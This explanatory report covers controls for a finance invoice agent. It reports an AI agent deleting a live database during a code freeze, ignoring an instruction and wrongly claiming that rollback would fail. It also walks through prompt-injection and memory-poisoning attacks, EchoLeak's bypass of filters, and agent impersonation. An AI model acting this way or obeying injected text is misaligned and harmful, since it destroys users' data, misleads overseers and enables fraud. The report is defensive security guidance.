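A stop condition is a rule for when an agent should give up or hand the work to a person. Without one, an agent that cannot finish its task is likely to continue until its budget runs out. Suppose the purchase-order system fails for a day and the agent cannot check 60 invoices. It might wait, write to the 60 suppliers for copies of the orders, or pay all the invoices because the suppliers' earlier ones were correct. A suitable stop condition would make the agent halt and alert accounts payable after three failed lookups.

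In the AISI exercise, nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. UK AISI explains that the need for such instructions had not been clear with models trained to behave well.

One case suggests that written instructions may not be enough to prevent unauthorised actions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a company that serves software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. On 18 July the agent deleted the live database, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

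SaaStr had been working on the application for only nine days, so the system was less established than readers might assume from the word "production". But the main facts are undisputed, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

SaaStr thinks the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to the live database during development. The freeze was a written instruction to the model, and the database still accepted the agent's commands. Replit responded by separating the development and live databases. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development copy, so an agent that ignores a freeze would damage test data rather than live data.

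The invoice agent's three-lookup rule should therefore be in the harness, which can count failures and refuse a fourth attempt. A person also needs a way to halt the agent. OpenAI points out that stopping a task and withdrawing its authority are separate operations. A credential the invoice agent has already passed to another service may still work after the head of accounts payable stops the agent, and work already under way may continue if the company only cancels the credential.

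### Authority for one task at a time

The most direct control is to give the agent authority for one task at a time instead of standing access to everything it might need. OpenAI calls this task-scoped authority and describes one way it can work. When someone starts a task, the system issues a token, a digital pass that identifies the agent and the requester and states the task's purpose and scope. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one system and one type of action, and these expire when the task ends.

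On Monday morning, for example, the invoice agent might receive authority to pay 312 listed invoices until six o'clock, each to the named supplier and up to the stated amount. The document-signing renewal is not on the list, so the payment system refuses it even if the agent has concluded that renewal would help.

How well this works depends on the list. The company bought an agent because it can handle cases that rules do not cover, such as the £500 delivery charge on the £7,900 order. That invoice is about 6% over the order. If the payment system allows a difference of up to 5%, a person has to check the invoice. If it allows 10%, the invoice goes through, as does any other that is up to 10% too high. A very tight scope also has a drawback. OpenAI notes that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight.

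Some tasks may not be worth giving to an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider other ways of handling repetitive work. Payments below £50,000 could arguably meet that standard in a large company, but it is hard to see how changing a supplier's bank details could.

### Human approval and its limits

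When consequential actions require approval, a person reviews what the agent proposes before it takes effect. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Taken literally, this recommendation would cover most of what the invoice agent does.

Suppose the company receives 400 invoices a week and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, or more than 13 hours in total. Nearly all the invoices would be correct, so the reviewer would soon have little reason to read them closely. This is approval fatigue, in which people who face a long run of sound requests start to approve them by habit. The company would then have a record of human approval for every payment, even though the reviewer did very little checking.

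A reviewer who is asked for fewer approvals can check each one more carefully. If the company required approval only for changes to bank details, payments to new accounts and payments with no purchase order, there might be 20 requests a week. The reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and still use only a quarter of the time. The existing £50,000 threshold is a poor guide because it catches large invoices that may be routine and misses the £1,200 contract.

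OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource it changes and the destination. A reviewer is more likely to question "New 12-month contract with the document-signing service, £1,200, no purchase order" than "Schedule payment, £1,200". These details should come from the payment system wherever possible, because an agent's own account can be wrong. After the Replit deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025).

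Human review worked in the AISI incident, where the maintainer rejected the malicious code. UK AISI nevertheless describes the margin in several cases as narrow, because it depended on people's vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. The maintainer was also reviewing a stranger's contribution, whereas a finance clerk who receives requests from the company's own agent has less reason to be suspicious. A company can test its reviewers by adding a few deliberately faulty requests to the queue and counting how many they reject.

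A second AI model could save time by screening the requests. OpenAI treats such a model's output as advisory. It can flag doubtful cases, but OpenAI warns against relying on it alone where an action must never happen automatically.

### Actions that the company can undo

A company is better off if it can reverse a mistake that gets past the other controls. It can hold payments for a day before they leave the bank, keep earlier versions of each supplier record and have the agent save emails as drafts. Replit's changes after the deletion included better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can work with the agent without risking live code.

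Reversing one bad action may also undo a day of good work. The Stack's coverage of the Replit case quotes a notice describing a rollback that affects the entire development environment, including edits made by people. In Replit's current backup system, restoring an old copy of a database does not delete the newer data, but customers need help from Replit's support staff to recover it.

The company also has less control once an action reaches someone outside it. It can separate the two Harlow Print records in a minute, but if the agent has already paid one branch's £6,000 to the other, staff have to ask for the money back. Cancelling the payment for the document-signing service may leave the contract in force.

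Somebody also has to notice the mistake in time. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. A one-day hold on payments is of little use if finance reviews the agent's work only once a month.

### The register row

The register needs at least two rows for unauthorised task execution by the invoice agent, because the merger and the renewal have different remedies and owners. Assessors should leave the scores open until they have evidence about this agent.

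| Field | Merged supplier records | Unplanned renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The invoice agent has the right to edit any supplier record, and its instructions do not define which edits belong to its task. It merges two records that look like duplicates, and one supplier's money goes to another. | The invoice agent can pay approved suppliers up to £50,000 without a matching purchase order. It renews a lapsing subscription to keep invoices moving and commits the company to a contract that nobody chose. |
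| Category | Payment errors | Unapproved spending |
| Likelihood, impact and exposure | Awaiting assessment | Awaiting assessment |
| Response type | Mitigate | Mitigate |
| Response description | Remove merging from the agent's editing tool; have staff merge records; keep earlier versions | Have the payment system refuse any payment without a purchase order until procurement approves it |
| Residual risk | The agent may still edit the wrong record. | A loosely worded purchase order may cover a renewal. |
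| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Head of procurement |
| Status | Open | Open |
| Agent identifier | FIN-AGENT-01 | FIN-AGENT-01 |

Before scoring either row, the owners can search the past three months of logs for merged records and for payments without a purchase order. Either event may already have happened without anyone complaining.

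## How can text that an agent reads change what it does?

An agent can stray from its task because it misread an instruction, as with the merged supplier records, or because an outsider wrote something for it to read. A fraudster who wants to change a supplier's bank details doesn't need a password for the supplier database if the invoice agent has access to it and reads everything sent to the invoice inbox.

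### Instructions and data in one sequence

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a payment program loads an invoice, the supplier's comments go into a field that the program stores and prints but never runs, so a comment worded as a command has no effect. Programmers sometimes fail to keep the two apart, and attackers exploit the mistake, but marking exactly which characters are data reliably fixes it.

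A language model receives its instructions and data as one long sequence of text. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents a method of testing agents by attacking them, describes this input as a context, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is data, such as documents, web pages, tool results and memory. The model should follow s and u and not act on any instructions in d. But any part of the sequence, including d, can affect what the model produces next.

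The harness can put labels around the data, and developers train models to respect the labels. This makes a model much less likely to follow instructions written in an invoice, but the labels are just more text in the model's input, and nothing enforces them the way a payment system enforces permissions.

Developers can't solve the problem by making the model ignore every request in the data, because some are legitimate. A supplier may ask the company to quote a reference number with its payment, and the agent should do so. *AutoPI* counts an injection as successful when the response violates the intent of the system prompt or the user. By that definition, the request for a reference number is harmless, but a hidden request in the same document to replace the bank details is an attack. To tell them apart, the model has to work out what the company would want.

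### Direct, indirect and persistent manipulation

Direct manipulation comes from the person who gives the agent its task. In the six agencies' example, an insider asks a patching agent to "clean up the firewall logs". These logs record traffic into and out of a network, so deleting them can destroy evidence of a break-in.

A filter would probably not flag the insider's request to delete logs, because an honest administrator might use the same words for routine housekeeping. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI defines direct prompt injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions. The insider's request doesn't override any instruction, so it would not obviously qualify. The better control is to check whether the person asking has the right to delete logs, since the agent is acting as a confused deputy.

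Attackers can manipulate an agent indirectly, through material it reads while working for someone else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and they warn that a web search can also bring hostile text into the agent's context. A tool can return instructions along with its results. A tool's description can also mislead, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

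With indirect manipulation, the user is usually innocent and may notice nothing. The attacker doesn't have to pick a target. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises those inboxes.

Persistent manipulation stays in the agent's memory after the original text is gone. If the invoice agent keeps notes on each supplier, a fraudster's email might lead it to save a note that a supplier has changed banks. The agent would then pay the wrong account when the supplier's genuine invoice arrives a month later.

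The delay affects how a company tests for the problem and how it recovers. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a study of injection by service providers, explains that researchers judge memory attacks by what the agent does after it retrieves the poisoned record. A test that ends once the agent has read the email would miss the harm. After an incident, staff have to find and remove the note as well as delete the email. That is much easier if the harness stores each note's source and date. The company can also forbid the agent to take payment details from its notes.

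### From the inbox to the payment

Suppose the company owes a supplier £30,000, and a fraudster sends an invoice in that supplier's name. The invoice includes a request, printed too faintly for a person to notice, to replace the supplier's bank details. The table shows how the invoice moves through the company's systems.

| Stage | What happens | Control that could stop it | How the control could fail |
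|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The email reaches the invoice inbox. | The mail system rejects senders that fail its identity checks. | The fraudster has broken into the supplier's real mailbox. |
| Conversion | The harness turns the attachment into text, including the faint print. | A filter looks for text that resembles an instruction or that a person could not see on the page. | The wording is new to the filter. |
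| Reading | The model reads the hidden text with the rest of the invoice. | Its training leads the model to disregard the request. | Training works most of the time but not always. |
| Tool call | The model calls the tool that edits supplier records. | The supplier database refuses any change of bank details from the agent. | The agent asks a clerk to make the change, and the clerk does. |
| Confirmation | The new account waits in the record. | A clerk phones the supplier before the change takes effect. | The clerk uses the phone number on the false invoice. |
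| Scheduling | The agent schedules £30,000 to the new account. | The payment system requires approval for a first payment to any account. | The reviewer approves it out of habit. |
| Release | The payment waits to leave the bank. | A one-day hold gives finance time to cancel. | Nobody looks at the list that day. |

The payment is too small to require approval under the existing rule, so unless the company adds some of the other controls, its only protection is the model's training.

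The filter and the model's training have to detect the attack, and the fraudster can keep rewording the text until they fail. The controls from the tool call onwards don't depend on the wording. The database can refuse a change of bank details whether it resulted from a hidden instruction, a forged letter or an honest mistake, so the same controls also protect the company against older kinds of invoice fraud.

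If the attack succeeds, investigators will need to connect the payment with the invoice that caused it. The harness should therefore log which documents the model had read before each tool call. Without that log, investigators would see a valid change to a supplier's record but no reason for it.

### EchoLeak

Indirect injection has worked against a widely used business product. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, chats and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) examines a flaw in Copilot, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, that let someone with no account at the company extract internal data by sending one crafted email. The recipient didn't have to click on anything.

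This was possible because Copilot had access to private data, read text from outsiders, and could send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and expects the same kind of flaw wherever a system has all three. In the familiar version of the attack, the model puts the stolen data into a link's address, and the data reaches the attacker's server when somebody clicks the link. EchoLeak was an extended version that needed no click.

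Microsoft already had two defences against such attacks. A classifier sorted text into harmless and suspicious, and a second defence removed links from Copilot's output. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past each in turn.

The data at risk included chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which reflects how bad an attack could be but gives little indication of how often attacks happen. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously.

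The research group Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Until then, customers could not repair the flaw themselves, but they could have limited the files Copilot could read. A register entry for an assistant that a vendor runs should rely on such limits, which the customer controls, as well as on the vendor's fixes.

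The invoice agent meets all three of Willison's conditions because it can look up purchase orders, read suppliers' invoices and send email to anyone. Payment fraud requires only text from an outsider and a tool that can change bank details.

### Measured success rates

The attack success rates that testers published in 2026 range from well under 1% to more than 95%. The models differ, but much of the spread comes from how hard the testers attacked and how they counted successes.

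The largest test by number of attempts was a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time (Dziemian et al., *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met criteria for concealing it. Some attempts succeeded against every model. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so a company can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

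Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports several kinds of results. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. One test used a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that the security-testing company Gray Swan selected from such contests. Another used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns through practice to attack agents. The Anthropic rows below show the results without filters designed to counter prompt injection.

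| Test | Model | Did the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, contest | 13 models | Yes; people could see the whole conversation. | Over 271,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Anthropic, fixed attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
| Anthropic, web browsing | Claude Fable 5.1 | No; testers developed the attacks on an older model. | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios |
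| Anthropic, coding, stronger version of Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | It had trained on the same scenarios beforehand. | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios |
| *BrowseSafe++* (2026), web browsing | Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | Up to 64 on each of 1,024 tasks | 30.66% of tasks |
| *BrowseSafe++*, web browsing | GPT-5.5 | Yes | Up to 64 on each of 1,024 tasks | 65.23% of tasks |
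| *BrowseSafe++*, web browsing | Kimi K2 | Yes | Up to 64 on each of 1,024 tasks | 95.41% of tasks |

On the fixed attacks, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most others failed 24% to 53% of the time. The choice of model can therefore change the risk considerably.

OpenAI's figures fall in the middle of the range. OpenAI reported in an update of 3 August 2026 that indirect attacks, which are hidden in content, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October result for a later model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are the greater concern for the invoice agent because most of what it reads comes from outside the company.

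Tests on office work are closer to the invoice agent's situation than tests on coding. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It includes a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and PromptArmor says no other known benchmark does.

These percentages come from attacks that testers chose to make, so they are not the chance that a company will suffer a fraud. Calculating that chance also requires an estimate of how often real attackers try.

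### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so a model that resists 99% of attacks may be less safe than that figure suggests. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, a fraudster who sends ten malicious invoices has about a 10% chance of at least one success, and one who sends a hundred has about a 63% chance.

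Real attempts are not independent, so the formula gives only a rough estimate. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that Anthropic has since replaced. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts 86% after ten attempts, but the actual rate was only 78.6% after 200. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others almost impossible, so repeated attempts at the hard ones added little.

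The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who adapts learns from each failure. In *BrowseSafe++*, testers began each task with an existing injection and then revised its text, for up to 64 attempts in all. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. Against GPT-5.5, revision raised the success rate from 0.49% to 65.23%. A company that tested its agent only with known attacks could therefore conclude that the agent was almost immune.

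How often an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* reports that attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of the tasks where they only had to affect the agent's answer, but on 7.90% of those where they had to make it change something in an application. For Kimi K2, the rates were 97.00% and 91.41%. An assessor of the invoice agent should look mainly at attacks that change something, because the fraudster wants a new account number in the supplier's record.

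An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is counted by attempt or by scenario. In an earlier coding test of Claude Fable 5.1, 9.26% of Shade's attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). The second figure shows what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Anthropic calls its coding tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact system they face, and each further attempt makes detection more likely. Both points apply only partly to the invoice agent. Anyone can email an invoice, so attempts take little effort. The agent also replies to suppliers, and a fraudster can learn from a reply that queries a purchase order how far the false invoice got. The company can make repeated attempts harder by alerting staff when the filter flags several invoices from the same sender.

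### Filters

A filter can examine text before the model reads it, or an action before it takes effect. Anthropic uses both kinds, so an attacker has to defeat both. Filters it calls probes inspect tool results for anything that resembles an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls.

In the browsing test, the two together reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack on Claude Fable 5.1 from ten to zero. However, the testers had developed those attacks against an older model and did not revise them to get past the filters. Against the stronger version of Shade, probes alone cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios that Shade could break fell only from 38 to 36. A filter like this makes an attacker work longer, so it is most useful when someone acts on its warnings.

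False alarms make the agent less useful. A genuine supplier who writes to announce a new bank account makes the same request as the fraudster, so a strict filter may stop both. If a filter wrongly stopped 2% of the company's 400 weekly invoices, staff would have eight more to read, which is manageable. At 20%, they would have 80 more, and the agent would save much less time.

A safety filter can also make an attack easier by causing a different model to answer. Anthropic runs separate classifiers for hacking and biology, and when one of them blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Substitution was much rarer in the tests of ordinary tool use. A company should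 still ask its vendor which other models may answer, because a test of the named model may not cover them.

### Model training

Developers can train a model on attacks until it learns to ignore them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that improves through self-play, which means training against an opponent that is also learning. OpenAI uses the attacker to find and fix weaknesses before release, because human testers can't keep up with the pace of new models.

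Training has made successful direct attacks rare, at least in OpenAI's own tests, where attacks generated by GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often, which suggests that teaching a model which requests in a document to ignore is harder.

A company benefits from this training without doing any work, but it can't inspect or adjust it. The training may also make the agent too suspicious. The agent might leave out a reference number that the supplier asked for, or send a clerk every invoice that contains a polite request. Developers therefore need to measure usefulness and resistance together, as several of the tests that *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* reviews do. The company can do the same by comparing how many of a few hundred past invoices the agent handles correctly before and after a change of model.

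### Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

A system can also stop outsiders' text from causing consequential actions, even if the model obeys that text completely. The simplest way is to remove a tool. If the invoice agent can't edit bank details, the fraudster's instruction to change them will fail. Having a clerk make these changes instead adds little work because suppliers rarely change banks. If five do so in a week and each change takes ten minutes, the clerk spends 50 minutes on them.

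A more thorough design splits the work between two models. One model reads the invoice but has no tools and can return only a few values in a fixed form, such as the invoice number, date and amount. Ordinary software checks these values against the purchase order and passes them to a second model, which has the tools but never receives the invoice. A hidden instruction can still corrupt a value, for example by making the amount too high, but it can't reach the model that makes payments.

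The split creates more work for clerks because processing unusual invoices often requires the free text that it removes. For example, the supplier's message explaining the £500 delivery charge would never reach the second model, so the £8,400 invoice would go to a clerk. The company could add a field for delivery charges, but it can't foresee every explanation a supplier might give, and the fraudster could use a field that accepted any text.

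It makes sense to apply the strictest design only to actions where a mistake would be expensive. The invoice agent could read letters freely to draft a question to a supplier, but a clerk would handle any change of bank details. The company should also limit the email tool to addresses already in the supplier records and stop the agent from changing those addresses. If the agent could change them, a hidden instruction could make it add the fraudster's address and then send purchase orders there.

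### The register row

The row belongs under payment fraud, and its main controls don't depend on recognising hostile text. The filter is a secondary control that warns staff of an attack. The risk of an insider asking an agent for something improper needs a separate row.

The linked record should hold the results of any injection test, with the exact model, the filters in use, the number of attempts and whether the attacker adapted.

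| Field | Prompt manipulation of the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Description | A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, and because the invoice agent can change bank details and pay up to £50,000 without approval, it alters a supplier's record and sends the next payment to the fraudster. The company loses up to £50,000 on each payment and still owes the supplier. |
| Category | Payment fraud |
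| OWASP code | ASI01 (2026 edition) |
| Likelihood, impact and exposure | Awaiting assessment |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response description | Have the supplier database refuse changes to bank and contact details from the agent; have staff confirm each change by phone, using a number already on file; require approval for the first payment to any account; bar the agent from taking payment details from its notes; filter incoming text and alert staff to repeated attempts |
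| Residual risk | A clerk may approve a false change, and hidden text may still distort an amount or an email. |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Status | Open |
| Agent identifier | FIN-AGENT-01 |

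## How can someone pass as a trusted agent?

A fraudster who can pass as the invoice agent does not need to mislead the real one with a hidden instruction, because the payment system will treat the fraudster's requests as the agent's own. Those requests bypass the model's training, its instructions and the limits in the harness. Only limits that the payment system enforces, such as required approval for payments above £50,000, still apply.

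### How an agent proves its identity

The company's register calls the invoice agent FIN-AGENT-01. Anyone can type that name, so a system that receives a request needs proof that the sender has a right to use it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), draft guidance written by people at OpenAI, Okta and other technology companies, says that every agent must have a credential tied to its name. Checking the credential is called authentication.

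An API key, the simplest credential, is a long string of characters that works like a password. Companies often keep the same key for years. A token carries its issuer's signature and normally an expiry time. The common kind, a bearer token, works for anyone who presents it.

A certificate links the agent's name to a public key, which anyone may see. The agent's software keeps a matching private key secret. When the software connects to the payment system, it uses the private key to sign data unique to that connection, and the payment system checks the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper can't copy it.

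| Credential | Does it name the agent? | Can a thief use a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | No, although the receiving system may keep a note of who has it | Yes, until someone replaces the key |
| Bearer token | Usually | Yes, until the token expires |
| Certificate | Yes | Only with the private key as well |

Kasselman and colleagues also say that the language model must never have access to any credential. The harness can hold the private key and sign requests, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't make the model reveal the key.

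A valid certificate shows that the sender controls the private key and that an issuer the payment system trusts has vouched for the name. It doesn't show whether the sender is a thief or whether the payment is part of the agent's task. OpenAI therefore treats an agent's identity as a combination of its software, the running copy, the task, and often the session. Including all of these in a request gives the payment system more to check, but none of them shows that the invoice is genuine.

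### Stolen and shared credentials

Suppose a developer copies the invoice agent's API key into a test program and leaves it in a shared folder. A contractor finds the key and uses it to schedule a £20,000 payment for goods the company never ordered. The payment system logs the payment under the agent's ID, FIN-AGENT-01. Monitoring software that looks for unusual behaviour may also miss it, because this agent schedules payments all day. *Assembly Required*, from IDPro, an association for identity specialists, compares an agent with poorly secured credentials to "a privileged insider with no audit trail".

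The harness keeps its own log of tool calls, which does not include the contractor's payment. Staff who compare the two logs each day would find a payment that the real agent never requested, unless the thief could also alter the harness's log.

The theft of a key is harder to investigate when agents share it. If three finance agents use the same key, the payment system can't tell them apart, and cancelling the key stops all three. Staff may hesitate to cancel it while they look for proof of the theft. If each agent has a separate identity, staff can stop one and leave the others working.

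Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. If the invoice agent receives a new credential every 15 minutes, the copy in the shared folder is useless by the next day. Kasselman and colleagues want this renewal to be automatic, and the issuer can check the agent's software and where it is running at each renewal.

A thief making one request a second could still schedule 900 payments in fifteen minutes, so the payment system also needs a limit on the total. Short-lived credentials help little if an attacker controls the server where the agent runs, because the attacker can collect each new one as it arrives.

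### The ServiceNow flaw

Many companies use ServiceNow's platform for internal services such as IT support. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that let an outsider with no account act as any user, including an administrator, by supplying that user's email address.

Passing as a trusted agent on ServiceNow's platform depended on two conditions. ServiceNow had added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with agents on the platform, and these connections used the same unchanging secret for every customer. Anyone who obtained the secret could pass as a trusted outside program. The connections also matched a sender to a user account by email address alone, with no second login check.

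AppOmni considers these weaknesses relatively low-risk on their own. An impostor could have sent support staff a misleading message in an administrator's name, but would not have seen the reply. The platform's AI agents made the weaknesses much more serious. ServiceNow supplied customers with an example agent that could create any kind of record, and in a test Costello used it to set up a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the impostor could give it.

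ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*. AppOmni reports that nearly half of its customers among the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, use the applications involved. AppOmni doesn't say how many of these customers had a vulnerable version.

No source reports an actual attack. ServiceNow said in a notice quoted by Red Hot Cyber that it was not aware of any exploitation against customers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) includes a 14 January 2026 assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed no exploitation. However, an attack would have been easy to miss because the platform would have treated the impostor's actions as those of a real user.

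AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the example agent. Customers hosted by ServiceNow generally did not need to do anything, but those running their own copies had to install an update. AppOmni warns that connections customers built themselves may have the same weaknesses. It recommends a second login check whenever a connection links an outside sender to an account, and a review before any new agent goes live.

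### A false agent with a familiar name

An attacker can impersonate a trusted agent or tool without stealing anything, by publishing one under a legitimate name or a similar one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this "squatting".

Suppose the invoice agent can query suppliers' agents, which it finds in a public directory. The supplier Harlow Print has an agent called "harlowprint-billing", and a fraudster registers "harlow-print-billing". The invoice agent chooses the wrong one and sends it a query about a purchase order. The fraudster's agent answers the query and mentions a new bank account. In the log, this looks like a routine exchange with a supplier, and the fraudster now knows what the company has ordered and at what price.

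Authentication alone doesn't prevent impersonation, because the false agent can have a valid certificate for its own name. The company has to find out beforehand which name belongs to Harlow Print. A clerk could phone the supplier for the exact identifier, as they would to confirm a change of bank details, and enter it in a registry of trusted agents. The harness would then block contact with any agent not in the registry.

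Suppose a company's agent registry lists 14 agents and a scan finds 15 running, but only 12 of them are in the registry. The three unlisted agents may be the work of an intruder, or of an employee who didn't know about the registry. The two that are listed but not running also need attention, because their credentials may still work and nobody is watching them.

The scan has to include agents on outside platforms. In the ServiceNow case, an attacker could use any active agent through the flawed connection, even if the customer had never made it available in any chat channel. AppOmni advises customers to review agents that have been idle for more than 90 days and switch off those they don't need.

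### Altered and repeated messages

Attackers can also exploit the messages that agents send each other. Suppose the company adds a warehouse agent, which tells the invoice agent when goods have arrived and how much to pay for them. An attacker who can alter the message might change £8,400 to £48,400, which is still below the approval limit. An attacker who can only copy the message might send it again a week later, so the company pays twice. In both cases the log contains a delivery confirmation from the warehouse agent followed by a normal payment.

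With mutual authentication, each agent checks the other's identity before they exchange data. The usual method is mutual TLS, a version of the encryption that protects websites. When a customer opens a bank's website, normally only the bank presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for all calls between agents and from agents to other services.

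Mutual TLS protects each connection separately, but a message may cross several. Large networks often contain equipment such as load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. A load balancer may end the warehouse agent's secure connection and open a new one to the invoice agent. The invoice agent then checks the load balancer's certificate instead of the warehouse agent's.

Kasselman and colleagues therefore describe ways for an agent to sign each message as well. If anyone changes a signed amount in transit, the signature no longer matches. The company can also keep the signed message as evidence of what the warehouse agent sent, which a secure connection doesn't provide.

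Signing a message doesn't stop an attacker from replaying it, because an exact copy has a valid signature too. The receiving system needs other checks. The message can include its intended recipient, an expiry time within minutes, and a unique number that the recipient will accept only once.

Tokens need similar protection. In one of the draft's examples, an attacker finds an access token in a log file or data left by a crashed program, and uses it for a new, larger transaction. A transaction token prevents this because it is valid only for one transaction with its original details. As a simpler safeguard, the payment system can refuse to pay twice for the same delivery, which also catches honest mistakes.

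### An agent that acts as a user

The quickest way to install the invoice agent may be to give it a clerk's login, but its payments then look like the clerk's. If one goes wrong, the clerk may get the blame, and investigators may not think to check the agent's instructions or the documents it read.

An agent with two clerks' logins can also get around the rule that one person edits bank details and another schedules the payment. It can do the first job as one clerk and the second as the other, and an auditor who reads the log would see two people following the rule.

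OpenAI advises companies to keep agents' identities separate from those of staff. An agent can still act for a clerk through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access without sharing a password. The clerk logs in to an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and approves the access the agent requests. The server then gives the agent a code, and the agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for a token.

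Under the arrangement Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the token names both the agent and the clerk, and the payment system must consider both before allowing a payment. The log can then show that FIN-AGENT-01 scheduled the payment on behalf of a particular clerk. When the agent runs on its own schedule, with no clerk involved, it gets a token in its own name.

Under the draft, a clerk's approval has to go through the authorisation server, which might send a notification to the clerk's phone. A "yes" in the agent's chat window is not enough. With such a check on the ServiceNow platform, the request to create an administrator account would have gone to the real administrator, who could have refused it.

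A shared credential can also conceal which agent made a request. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, Karthik Rampalli described systems in which one agent starts several helpers and lets them use its credential. Every request then appears to the receiving system to come from the first agent, so investigators can't tell which helper made a mistake.

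The remedy is to give each helper its own credential and record every transfer of authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this record a grant chain. The chain for the invoice agent's Monday payments might contain two entries.

| Who gives the authority | Who receives it | What it allows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of accounts payable | FIN-AGENT-01 | Pay 312 listed invoices | Monday, 18:00 |
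| FIN-AGENT-01 | FIN-AGENT-01-A, a helper | Look up the purchase orders for those invoices | Monday, 12:00 |

If the helper tries to schedule a payment, the payment system can refuse because the second entry doesn't allow it. If the invoice agent makes a wrong payment, investigators can trace its authority back to a person. Kasselman and colleagues say the audit log should record the agent, the person it acts for, the action, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the time. They also require that any tampering with the log be detectable.

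### The state of the standards

Companies can already buy most of these controls, but the guidance on combining them for agents is unfinished. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues explains how to apply existing protocols, including OAuth and mutual TLS, and proposes no new ones. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's working group on the identity of running programs had adopted the draft, and a new version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it. As a working group document, it can still change a good deal.

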